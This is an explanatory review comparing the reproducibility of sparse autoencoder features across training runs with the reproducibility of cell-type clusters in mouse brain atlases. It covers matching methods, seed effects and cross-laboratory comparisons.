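Random directions are also a lenient baseline, because a network's activations don't fill the space evenly. If they varied almost entirely within 100 of the 768 dimensions, unrelated features would mostly lie in those 100, and the formula would give a chance level of about 0.46. The average of 0.33 that Paulo and Belrose report for disputed partners is about twice the level for random directions, so those features are not simply random. But *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a research update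 on an earlier comparison, found that features with a maximum cosine below 0.5 were distributed very much like those of random dictionaries.

As a more demanding control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of the language model GPT-2, with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, the share of features that recurred in nearly every run fell sharply, while SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 still had a large group of recurring features. The recurrence in the real network therefore isn't just a product of the SAE's design and training procedure.

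### Dictionaries agree long after reconstruction stops improving

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) compares agreement between dictionaries with the random level over the course of training. The main test used 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when dictionaries trained from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level.

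A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would have concluded that the features were not reproducible at all. Low agreement between two SAEs may therefore mean only that training ended early. It may also have another cause, because in some other settings more training helps only up to a point.

The multiples are hard to compare across networks because the random level differs. In the small transformer it must be about 0.73/2.44, or 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. Liu also trained SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia-410M, a larger language model, and found 4.3 to 4.7 times random for a range of dictionary sizes. A few thousand random features in that model's 1,024 dimensions would score only about 0.13, which puts the cosine between 0.5 and 0.6, lower than the small transformer's 0.73.

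High agreement can also be misleading. When Liu reset features that had stopped activating, as some training recipes do, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Liu attributes the spike to the training dynamics, not to anything the SAEs had learned about the network.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar lag. With limited computing time, decoder similarity could be within 1.5% of the random level even when reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training brought the decoder vectors closer together, but agreement on when features activate and what they do lagged behind.

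The lag may be partly because an SAE can do quite well with almost any directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with baselines in which part of the SAE kept its random starting weights or stayed close to them. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests how well the network's behaviour can be changed through its features. If random directions work nearly as well, training would do little to make two dictionaries converge.

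### Matching by behaviour

Two features can also match because they activate on the same inputs, or because removing them changes the network in the same way. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define these as activation similarity and causal similarity. If z and z′ are the activations of two features, their activation similarity is

ρ = E[zz′] / √(E[z²] E[z′²]),

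where E is the average over inputs. It is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Causal similarity applies the same formula to the changes in the network's output when each feature's contribution is removed.

Two features can match exactly in decoder direction but not at all in activation, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. If a concept has one direction and each SAE splits it into a weekday feature and a weekend feature, the weekday feature in one SAE and the weekend feature in the other have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Conversely, if two concepts always appear together at equal strength but have orthogonal directions, a feature for the first in one SAE and a feature for the second in the other have a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

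Splitting a feature lowers activation similarity by a predictable amount. If one SAE has a single feature and the other divides that feature's activations equally between two features with the same direction, each of the two has a similarity of √(1/2), or 0.71, with the single feature. With three equal parts, the similarity is 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7, the two-way split would therefore count as a match, but the three-way split would not.

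Optimal transport, a method for comparing distributions, handles splits by letting a feature match several others. Suvorikova and colleagues give each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. An algorithm then looks for a way to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other, favoring moves between features that activate together. In a tiny story-writing model, 99% of the weight of a feature whose top words were "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a feature with the same top words in another SAE. But this made up only 55% of the second feature's weight, so the second feature also covers something else.

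*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport to compare individual features. It represents each feature as the collection of activation vectors on which the feature is active, weighted by how strongly it is active, and measures the distance between two such collections. This method can compare features from different layers.

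The most direct test of a match is to remove a feature, remove its match in the other SAE instead, and compare how each removal changes the network's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this test on two image-processing networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and used the Hungarian algorithm to match them to features in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the change from removing the original feature.

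| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

Every pair that passed the interchangeability test had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. The strict rule therefore missed no interchangeable pairs in these settings, but it accepted many pairs that were not interchangeable. No pair passed when Li matched features to SAEs with random decoder vectors or shuffled the partners among trained features. When Li allowed a weighted combination of features to replace the match, at most 11 of the low-cosine pairs passed in any setting.

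Li's formula for the error at the SAE's own layer shows why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough. With decoder cosine c, activation similarity ρ, and r the overall size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Under the same tolerance, this error must be at most 0.25. For any c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². A pair can therefore pass only if cρ is at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if both features activate on the same inputs. This layer-level check disagreed with the full test on 23 to 34 pairs per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on cosines, which needed a decoder threshold of 0.96.

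These were SAEs for images, each trained on only 4,000 pictures, so the percentages may be quite different for language models. The percentages also depend on the tolerance Li chose. In the first setting, the share that passes rises from 7.5% to 16.3% as the permitted error increases from 0.1 to 0.5.

A closely matched feature may have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested the matches for 22 target features in a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one. In the degraded SAE, one match had a cosine of 0.92 but never activated for its target, so removing it had no effect. The good SAE had two such matches, both with cosines above 0.9999. Across both SAEs, cosine correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of how specifically removal affected the target.

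Gerasimov and colleagues describe an anonymous manuscript under review, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders* (2026), that compares matching methods. It evaluates cosine and transport matches by the effects of removing a feature or substituting its partner. Such tests are a useful check on any matching rule, but they depend on the inputs. Li, for instance, could score only features that were active on at least eight images in each of two test sets. For rarer features, the decoder vectors may be the only thing to compare.

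### Close matches and close rivals

A cosine threshold is applied to each pair of features separately, without regard to other candidates. A feature with a cosine of 0.85 with one candidate and 0.84 with another can pass, although the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. If a feature's best candidate has a cosine of 0.65 and the next has 0.10, the match may fail even though the closest candidate is clear. The best-vs-next score for clusters would tend to favour the second case because the gap between the top two candidates is much larger.

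That score can be high when the best candidate is a poor match and the next is even worse. It can also be low for a cluster that has clearly recurred, if the second dataset splits it into two nearly identical clusters.

The Gillis lab's usual threshold for best-vs-next scores is also 0.7, but the two numbers are unrelated because the cluster score is a probability and the feature score is the cosine of an angle. Chance raises both scores, by an amount that depends on the number of cells for clusters and mainly on the dimension for features.

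Feature researchers could adopt part of the cell-side test with little extra work. The table of cosines already contains every feature's second-best candidate, so they could report the gap between the two highest values along with the share above 0.7. A small gap could mean either that the second dictionary split the feature or that it merely contains two similar ones, and activation similarity could help distinguish these cases.

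## The same data with a new random seed

The narrowest kind of repetition changes only the random seed. SAE researchers have directly measured the effect of this change. Researchers who cluster cells have also measured it directly for small datasets, but for large taxonomies they have usually run a related, easier test.

### Two dictionaries from the same activations

Paulo and Belrose first released their study in January 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. Its main experiment uses Pythia 160M, a small language model with public training data. The researchers trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the feedforward block in the model's sixth layer. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs.

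Under the strict rule, which combines an encoder matching and a decoder matching, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. The similarities fell into two groups, close counterparts and nearly unrelated pairs. The percentage still depends on the cosine threshold of 0.7. Pairs on which both matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, so many of them probably fall just below the threshold.

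EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% for the same kind of comparison in an earlier blog post. That analysis required both cosines to exceed 0.7 but did not require both matchings to choose the same partner. The paper's stricter rule should lower the figure by less than one percentage point, because, according to the post, the threshold alone already excludes over 99% of the features whose two partners differ. Something else probably changed between the two analyses to cause the rest of the drop.

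In the study's most prominent result, two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. The Pythia comparison used a different language model, text and dictionary size, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the drop from 42% to 30%.

### A third of the features appear in only one of nine runs

With only two runs, a feature might lack a counterpart by chance. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M and matched features between all 36 pairs of SAEs. For every group of two to nine SAEs, they calculated the share of one SAE's features that had no counterpart in any of the others. With all nine SAEs, that share was still about 35%.

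If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in each other run, the share missing from all eight would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. The actual share is 27 times higher, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. About a third recur rarely or never, so the rest must turn up in roughly two thirds of the other runs to bring the overall average to 42%.

More runs therefore do little to complete the inventory. Each SAE has about 11,500 features that none of the other eight contain, so the nine runs produced around 103,000 one-off features. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of one-off features falls slowly as runs are added, and that a curve levelling off above zero fits this decline better than one that falls towards zero. But they fitted the curve to groups of at most nine SAEs, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with a hundred. Gerasimov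 and colleagues have since used a much larger set of runs to estimate how likely individual features are to reappear.

How often a feature is active partly predicts whether it will recur. The most active features in the first SAE usually had counterparts in all eight others, and the least active had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched features were active more often than features that recurred every time, so discarding rare features would not leave a fully reproducible dictionary.

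### Dictionary size, sparsity and training time

Paulo and Belrose then varied the settings of the Pythia SAEs one at a time. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did TopK SAEs with more active features per activation. Longer training increased the overlap. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers of the language model and lower in the early layers and the final layer.

The effect of size is a problem because researchers build large dictionaries to capture more of what a network represents. The effect doesn't depend entirely on the cosine threshold. EleutherAI also tried a lenient rule that ignored the cosines and counted a feature as matched if the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner. At 131,000 features, over 30% still failed. The group stopped at that size because the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and its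 running time grows with the cube of the number of features.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found much higher agreement with smaller dictionaries. They trained three TopK SAEs per setting, again with the same data in the same order, and called a feature stable if its nearest neighbour in both other dictionaries had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. These are their results with 64 active features:

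| Language model | Features in dictionary | Training tokens | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64% |
| Pythia 160M | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 16,384 | 500 million | 56% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 500 million | 57% |

No single number describes how much SAEs of Pythia 160M depend on the seed. One study reports 42% for this language model and the other reports 67%. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary less than half as large and trained it on the output of a whole layer instead of one feedforward block. Their matching rule is looser because it ignores the encoder and lets several features share a partner, but it is also stricter because it requires a match in two other runs instead of one.

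Their matches seem genuine. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 for Pythia 70M. The median correlation between a feature and its second-best match was at most 0.03.

On Pythia 70M, the share of stable features fell from 64% with 64 active features to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Part of the last drop comes from dead features, which made up 69% of the dictionary with 256 active features, but only about 16% of its live features were stable. Lim and colleagues note that Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same downward trend.

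One likely reason is that looser sparsity leaves more freedom in choosing directions. The activations have 512 dimensions, so with 512 active features, almost any set of 512 directions could in principle rebuild any activation exactly. Reconstruction error would then not favor one dictionary over another, and 256 active features is already half that number. Another possible reason is that the runs with 256 active features trained badly, since Lim and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout and most of the features died.

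Training time mattered as much. In dictionaries with 64 active features, Lim and colleagues looked at features that were active often enough to judge and that recurred in both other runs or in neither. Of these, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. This fits Liu's finding that dictionaries keep converging long after their reconstruction error levels off. The 42% for Pythia 160M might therefore rise with training beyond 8 billion tokens.

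All these runs also used the same data order, which Lim and colleagues think makes dictionaries easier to match. Dictionaries from SAEs trained with different data orders would probably match less closely.

### Why earlier studies found more than 90%

The low figures were surprising partly because earlier work had reported stable dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose cite two studies, Braun et al. (2024) and Leask et al. (2025), in which SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared over 90% of their features. Those SAEs had fewer features and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

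To test the second difference, Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity, and so did Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Smaller dictionaries also overlap more, so both differences help explain the earlier results, although the experiments don't show how much each contributed. The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching probably mattered less.

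They attribute the disagreement between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error and stops where no small change helps, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous. When two features are nearly tied for the last active place, a tiny change in the input can drop one of them from a substantial activation to zero. Under ReLU, an activation falls to zero gradually.

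EleutherAI suggests that ReLU SAEs may be more stable because they enforce sparsity less aggressively, which it says is also why they have fallen out of favour. Researchers who moved to TopK for its better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction may therefore have given up some replicability. Newer training methods, such as the weight regularisation in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, are meant to restore it.

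### Features without a partner can still make sense

Paulo and Belrose used an automated test to check whether the unmatched features were all noise, in which case researchers could drop them and keep the rest. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 text examples that activated a feature and wrote a short explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to try to tell 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The average feature scored 0.72, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

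Features that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in a single run also scored highly. For example, one such feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The Hungarian algorithm matched it to a feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of only 0.10. That feature seemed to respond to fragments of words, and its explanation scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their contrast, so the examples show that interpretable features can appear in only one run, but not how common these features are.

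A feature with no counterpart may also be present in the second SAE in another form, for instance split among several features. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this kind of explanation. They see an SAE as one useful way to divide the space of activations into categories, and other runs may divide it differently.

### Rerunning a clustering

Cell clustering also has local optima. The two most common algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, start with every cell in its own group. They visit the cells in random order and move each one to a neighbouring group if that improves a score for how well the groups fit the links in the graph. They then treat each group as a single node and repeat. Leiden adds a step that keeps every group well connected. Visiting the cells in a different order can produce different groups with nearly the same score.

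To compare two clusterings of the same cells, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It considers every pair of cells, and the two clusterings agree on a pair if both put the cells together or both keep them apart. The index corrects the share of agreements for chance:

ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Identical clusterings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

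The choice of software package, like the seed, can change the clusters. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* compares the two leading packages, Seurat and Scanpy, on a dataset of about 10,000 blood cells. When each package ran the whole analysis with its own default settings, the ARI between their clusterings was only 0.53. With matching settings and the same graph as input, their Leiden clusterings were identical, but their Louvain clusterings still differed.

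An ARI can't be compared with the 42% for SAEs, because it mostly reflects what happens to large clusters, which contain most of the pairs. If 10,000 cells form nine clusters of 1,100 and two of 50, and a second run merges only the two small clusters, the ARI is still 0.9997. By the count that SAE researchers use, only nine of the 11 clusters, or 82%, have recurred. A taxonomy with thousands of small clusters could lose many of them with little effect on the ARI.

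Asking for more clusters can make the results depend more on the seed, at least in simple datasets. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* reran Leiden with five seeds on data about which stretches of DNA are open in each cell. Most, but not all, reruns at the same setting gave the same number of clusters. When the researchers forced simple datasets into more clusters than they contained, agreement between seeds fell because the algorithm split real groups at random. Dictionary size has a similar effect on SAEs, but "too many" features is much harder to define because nobody knows the correct number in a language model.

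### Finding the stable numbers of clusters

A tool called scICE, short for single-cell Inconsistency Clustering Estimator, makes reseeding a routine check. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *scICER*, describe how it works and present their own version for Seurat. The program runs Leiden many times for each candidate number of clusters and compares the results cell by cell. When every cell belongs to exactly one cluster, a cell's similarity between two runs is

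(cells in both of its clusters) / (cells in the larger of the two).

The average over all cells is the similarity of the two runs. The inconsistency coefficient is 1 divided by the expected similarity between runs, so it equals 1 if the runs always agree. By default, the program classifies a cluster count as stable if the coefficient is at most 1.005.

In the example with 11 clusters, the 9,900 cells in large clusters score 1 and the other 100 score 0.5, so the average is 0.995. If every pair of runs differed this much, the coefficient would be almost exactly 1.005. A cut-off that looks strict can therefore accept a clustering in which two of the 11 clusters appear in some runs but not in others.

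Yu and colleagues tested their version on 48 real and simulated datasets of about 700 to 12,000 cells, with 2 to 20 clusters each. Given the same graphs, it selected the same best number of clusters as the original scICE in 44 datasets. The two programs' full lists of stable cluster numbers were identical in only 23, so whether a number counts as stable may depend on the program used. The lists also changed with how researchers prepared the counts and built the graph.

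Stable clusters can also be too coarse. In two of the test datasets, the program found six and ten stable clusters, but some of them mixed several subtypes of T cells, a kind of immune cell. Running it again on only the mixed clusters raised the totals to seven and twelve and brought them closer to the known answer. Changing the seed can reveal an arbitrary split, but it can't reveal that an algorithm is merging two real cell types if it merges them every time.

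### Core and intermediate cells

The Allen Institute has also tested its taxonomies by checking how reliably each cell belongs to its cluster. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018) sorted 23,822 cells from two areas of the mouse cortex into 133 clusters. They then ran 100 trials to see whether each cell returned to its original cluster. They used the term "core cells" for the 21,195 that did so in more than 90 trials, and "intermediate cells" for the other 2,627 (11%).

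Intermediate cells made up about 14% of the inhibitory neurons and 10% of the excitatory neurons, but only 2% of the remaining cells, most of which were non-neuronal. Many fell between closely related clusters where the expression of many genes changes gradually, so the choice of cluster for these cells is partly arbitrary.

*Cortical somatostatin long-range projection neurons and interneurons exhibit divergent developmental trajectories* describes a check of this kind. The researchers set aside a fifth of the cells and trained a classifier to tell each pair of clusters apart, using the ten most distinctive genes of each. They used the classifier to assign the set-aside cells to clusters, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They counted a cell as core only if it was always assigned to the same cluster.

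Yao and colleagues tested how reliably cells from the whole mouse brain could be assigned to a fixed set of 5,322 clusters. They calculated each cluster's average expression from four fifths of the cells, then assigned each remaining cell to the cluster with the nearest average. The median accuracy was 87% for clusters and 98% for subclasses. With only the 500 genes they had picked for imaging, it fell to 77% for clusters but barely changed for subclasses, at 97%.

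High accuracy in this test doesn't mean that a new run would draw the same boundaries. If cells are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no natural groups, an algorithm might cut the line at 0.3. The averages of the two clusters are then 0.15 and 0.65, and the halfway point between them is 0.4. Only the cells between 0.3 and 0.4 go to the wrong cluster, so the accuracy is 90% even though the boundary is arbitrary. Another run might cut at 0.7 and be just as accurate. The corresponding test for SAEs would measure reconstruction error on new text, and two dictionaries with very different features can score equally well on it.

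Repeated clustering of subsamples comes closer to a real rerun. *Identification of cell types in a mouse brain single-cell atlas* (2018) reclustered smaller sets of cells from a large dataset and found nearly all the broad cell types again. The first round of clustering produced fewer clusters than the full data had, but further rounds within each cluster recovered more detail. Smaller samples also contain less information, so we can't tell from the missing clusters how much a new seed alone would change. Tasic and colleagues combined many rounds of clustering on resampled data and recorded how often two cells ended up in the same cluster. A consensus of this kind should vary less between seeds than a single run, and Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were each single runs.

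### The missing whole-brain rerun

The closest counterpart to the SAE result would come from clustering the same millions of brain cells again with a new seed and counting how many of the 5,322 clusters reappear. Yao and colleagues do not include such a rerun in their robustness tests, and no one seems to have published a comparable count for any other whole-brain taxonomy.

Chance can affect their method at several steps. It calculates the principal components from a random subset of cells, searches for neighbours approximately and divides the graph with Leiden. It then repeats these steps inside each cluster, so a different boundary in an early round changes which cells the later rounds can separate. However, the program merges two clusters unless at least eight genes clearly distinguish them, which should remove many of the random splits that the chromatin benchmark found. This rule does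 not determine where a boundary belongs when expression changes gradually.

Matching clusters would be simpler than matching SAE features. Both runs would contain the same cells, so researchers could compare the clusters' members directly, without MetaNeighbor or a cosine threshold. They would have to use the software's output before any manual revision, and report the share of clusters that recur at each size as well as an overall index.

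## Cell clusters across laboratories and techniques

Several teams have compared clusters from different animals, techniques, institutes and species, which is a harder test than repeating the clustering with a new random seed. Broad groups of cells nearly always recurred. The finest clusters agreed much less, and their agreement is harder to measure.

### Seven datasets from the motor cortex

A consortium of laboratories chose the mouse motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, as the starting point for a brain-wide atlas. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* describes seven RNA datasets totaling 526,373 cells and nuclei. The Allen Institute produced six, and the Broad Institute produced the seventh. Three contain whole cells and four contain nuclei. Five use droplets, which capture many cells but sequence each one less deeply. The other two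 use SMART-Seq, which sequences fewer cells (about 6,300 per dataset) in much greater depth.

The atlas gives several counts of cell types. The largest, 116, comes from clustering all seven datasets together. It includes 59 types of inhibitory neuron, 31 types of excitatory neuron and 26 types of non-neuronal cell. Of the 116 types, 86 contain cells from every dataset. The other 30 are either extremely rare or non-neuronal. Most datasets contain few non-neuronal cells because the laboratories sorted their samples to enrich for neurons.

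The program linked similar cells across datasets before it drew any boundaries, and kept two clusters separate only if some genes distinguished them consistently across datasets. The method therefore guaranteed some agreement, so the result doesn't show that seven separate analyses would find the same 116 types.

For a more independent test, the team clustered each dataset separately and compared the results with MetaNeighbor. They found 70 clusters that recurred in at least two datasets with an AUROC above 0.7. This cut-off applies to best-vs-next scores between reciprocal best hits, so it is stricter than a one-vs-all cut-off of 0.7, which would probably have excluded very little.

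However, two datasets out of seven is a lenient threshold when six come from the same institute and the team used the same clustering software on all seven, though most clusters did have reciprocal matches across all the datasets. The 70 that passed come from the separate clusterings, so they are not 70 of the 116 joint types.

The team then tested how finely they could divide the cells before replicability suffered. They ran three widely used software packages without tuning them and merged their clusters step by step, always choosing the merger that made the packages agree best. At each step they counted how many clusters recurred across datasets. Replicability was limited once there were more than about 30 to 50 clusters. The atlas's own clusters should do better than these automatic ones, since the team checked that specific genes distinguished the atlas's clusters. For the joint clusterings,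 the median best-vs-next score was above 0.8 with fewer than 50 clusters and about 0.7 with 50 to 120.

Another test measured how well clusters predict data that the clustering did not use. The researchers split the genes into two sets and clustered the cells using only the first. They calculated each cluster's average expression of the second set in some of the cells, then used these averages to predict expression of the same genes in the remaining cells. Predictions are poor when there are too few clusters, because dissimilar cells share an average, and averages are noisy when there are too many, because each comes from too few cells.

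Within a single dataset, the largest samples supported up to about 600 clusters. When the clusters came from a joint analysis of several datasets, the test supported only about 100. Sample size may explain part of this gap, because the figure of 100 comes from a small SMART-Seq dataset and larger samples support more clusters. The prediction error had no sharp minimum, so a wide range of cluster numbers did almost equally well.

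The consortium also measured DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, and open chromatin, the stretches of DNA accessible to proteins. Both are epigenetic data, which record the state of a cell's DNA instead of its RNA. Clustering the methylation data alone gave 42 types, and clustering the chromatin data alone gave 33. When the researchers combined both with the RNA data, two different programs each found 56 types. All of these types are neuronal, so the counts should be compared with the 90 neuronal types in the joint RNA taxonomy, not with all 116.

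This was again a joint analysis, which matched cells by assuming that active genes have low methylation and open chromatin. But the resulting types also had consistent epigenetic patterns at sites the programs had not used, which is better evidence. The atlas concludes that the data support between about 30 and 116 cell types, partly because some cells may vary continuously.

### Two atlases of the whole mouse brain

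The whole-brain comparison by French and colleagues is a more independent test, because two institutes each collected and clustered their own data. The Allen Institute's atlas, by Yao and colleagues, used 317 mice and consists almost entirely of whole cells, while the Broad Institute's used nuclei from 55 mice.

The two taxonomies have similar numbers of groups only at the finest level, where each has just over 5,000 clusters. The Allen Institute's *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain integrated taxonomy*, which merges them, lists 16 classes and 223 metaclusters for the Broad atlas, compared with 34 classes and 338 subclasses for the Allen atlas. The similar cluster totals could be a coincidence, since each depends on when the analysts stopped splitting. But the same regions seem to be the most diverse in both atlases. Across regions, their cluster counts correlated at 0.91, although their cell counts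 correlated at only 0.71.

#### Marker genes and earlier attempts at matching

Both teams published short lists of marker genes, with a median of four genes per cluster. French and colleagues first tested each list in the atlas it came from. When they ranked all cells by average expression of a cluster's markers, the mean AUROC was 0.945 for the Allen atlas and 0.926 for the Broad atlas. But only 304 Allen clusters and 287 Broad clusters scored higher on their own markers than every other cluster did. When they compared each cluster only with the other cluster that scored highest on its markers, the mean AUROC was below 0.3, so a cell from the other cluster usually ranked higher. Choosing the highest scorer from thousands of clusters lowers the AUROC, but a list that identified its cluster would still score above 0.5.

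Comparing the lists between atlases worked no better. After a strict correction for the millions of possible pairs, only 30 pairs of clusters shared significantly more markers than expected. A looser correction gave 1,826 pairs.

Average expression profiles are also hard to compare directly. Although the two atlases agreed closely on how strongly each gene is expressed overall, clusters tended to resemble other clusters from the same atlas more than their counterparts in the other. MetaNeighbor reduces this problem by ranking within each dataset.

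Three other large studies had tried to match their cell groups to the Allen clusters, and most of their matches were ambiguous. A methylation study matched 87.7% of the Allen clusters to at least one of its 4,673 groups, but only 145 of the matches were one-to-one. A chromatin study matched 19.5% of the clusters. A study of neurons that connect to the spinal cord matched its 76 types to 291 clusters, with no one-to-one matches.

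If some Allen clusters were especially robust, these studies should share more clusters than expected by chance. All three shared only 32, fewer than the roughly 49 expected. However, the spinal cord study covers a narrow set of neurons, and the other two studies shared 934 clusters, slightly more than the 889 expected.

#### The 2,009 reciprocal pairs

French and colleagues then ran MetaNeighbor on all 8.3 million cells and nuclei, using 3,534 variable genes. Nearly all the one-vs-all scores were very high, but the best-vs-next scores averaged only 0.598 with Allen clusters as the reference and 0.627 with Broad clusters.

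Many of the clusters have around 100 cells, and two interchangeable clusters of that size would average about 0.53 by the earlier calculation. The observed average is therefore only slightly above chance. For reference clusters of more than 100 cells, 36.4% of the best-vs-next scores were statistically significant, compared with 25.9% for smaller ones. These shares are conservative because the team corrected for thousands of tests.

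There were 2,009 reciprocal best hits, which include 38% of the Allen clusters and 40% of the Broad clusters. The matched Allen clusters hold 50.2% of the cells, and the matched Broad clusters hold 76.2% of the nuclei. The share of nuclei is high partly because a few Broad clusters are very large. The ten largest contain 52.4% of all the nuclei, while the ten largest Allen clusters contain 28.9% of the cells. The 38% and 40% figures are more relevant to whether a typical cluster recurs.

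It is misleading to compare the proportions of clusters in reciprocal pairs with the 42% of features that Paulo and Belrose found in two SAEs of Pythia 160M, although the figures look very similar. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, whereas the atlases differed in their animals, laboratories, techniques and clustering. Feature matches also had to pass a similarity threshold, while cluster matches did not need a minimum score. The reciprocal pairs' best-vs-next scores averaged only somewhat above 0.65, so many pairs would have failed the 0.7 cut-off used in the motor cortex study. With stricter thresholds, French and colleagues kept 612 high-confidence pairs, or about 12% of the clusters in each atlas.

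They also merged similar clusters, in case one atlas had divided the same cells more finely, but this produced only slightly more pairs.

The number of pairs is weak evidence that the matches are correct, because symmetric random scores could produce more (about 2,586 by the earlier formula). French and colleagues also tried asymmetric scores to get a more independent set of pairs, but their main text reports only the count from symmetric scores.

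A more realistic possibility is that the two atlases agree on subclasses but divide them differently. Suppose the clusters of both atlases fall evenly into the same 338 subclasses, with about 15.7 Allen clusters and 14.9 Broad clusters in each. Suppose also that MetaNeighbor always identifies the right subclass, but the scores inside it are random. The expected number of reciprocal pairs per subclass is then

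(15.7 × 14.9)/(15.7 + 14.9 − 1) ≈ 7.9,

or about 2,670 in total. Even perfect agreement on subclasses combined with no agreement on clusters could therefore produce more than 2,009 pairs. To show that the individual clusters match, one needs evidence that could reveal a wrong partner from the right subclass.

#### Checks that the matching did not use

Location in the brain is the most useful such evidence, because neither the clustering nor MetaNeighbor used it. Both institutes recorded which region they had cut each sample from, and French and colleagues translated these records into 19 common regions. In 80.8% of the reciprocal pairs, the region that contributed the most cells was the same in both atlases, compared with 31.6% of 972 pairs that the team had matched using marker genes. The top two regions matched in 45.6% of the 996 reciprocal pairs with cells from at least two regions.

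These results rule out matching that is random across the whole brain. They are less informative about matches within a subclass, because related neurons often come from the same region, so a wrong match could easily pass the test. The marker-based pairs are also a weak baseline, since many of them may not even match the right broad type.

French and colleagues ran a finer test using spatial data from MERFISH, which measures several hundred genes in intact slices of brain and so records each cell's position. Yao and colleagues had already assigned these cells to Allen clusters. French and colleagues assigned the same cells to Broad clusters and measured the distance between the centres of matched clusters. Reciprocal pairs were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-best match and 3.12 mm for the marker-based pairs.

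The next-best match is a much better baseline, because it is usually a close relative of the best one. But the test is not fully independent of gene expression, because the same MERFISH cells are assigned to both the Allen and the Broad clusters based on their expression. If an Allen cluster and a Broad cluster had identical expression profiles, they would be assigned the same cells, and the distance between them would be zero wherever in the brain those cells were. A closer match in expression therefore tends to give a shorter distance. The records of where the samples came from don't have this problem, though they are much coarser.

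A smaller comparison also avoids this problem. French and colleagues took 135 clusters from a separate spatial study of 109 genes in other mouse brain cells and looked for their best matches in the two atlases. For 41 of them, the best matches in both atlases belonged to reciprocal pairs. The team then compared where these clusters lay in three spatial datasets and found good agreement for all but one. The cells came from different experiments, so their positions could have disagreed. But with only 135 clusters, the study provides little evidence about the finest divisions in the atlases.

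The team also checked 17,450 genes that it had left out of the matching. For each gene, it calculated the correlation between expression in the Allen clusters and expression in the matching Broad clusters. The average correlation was 0.357, but each gene's expression in one dataset correlated more strongly with its own expression in the other than with that of about 95% of other genes. For 34.8% of the genes, no other gene correlated as well.

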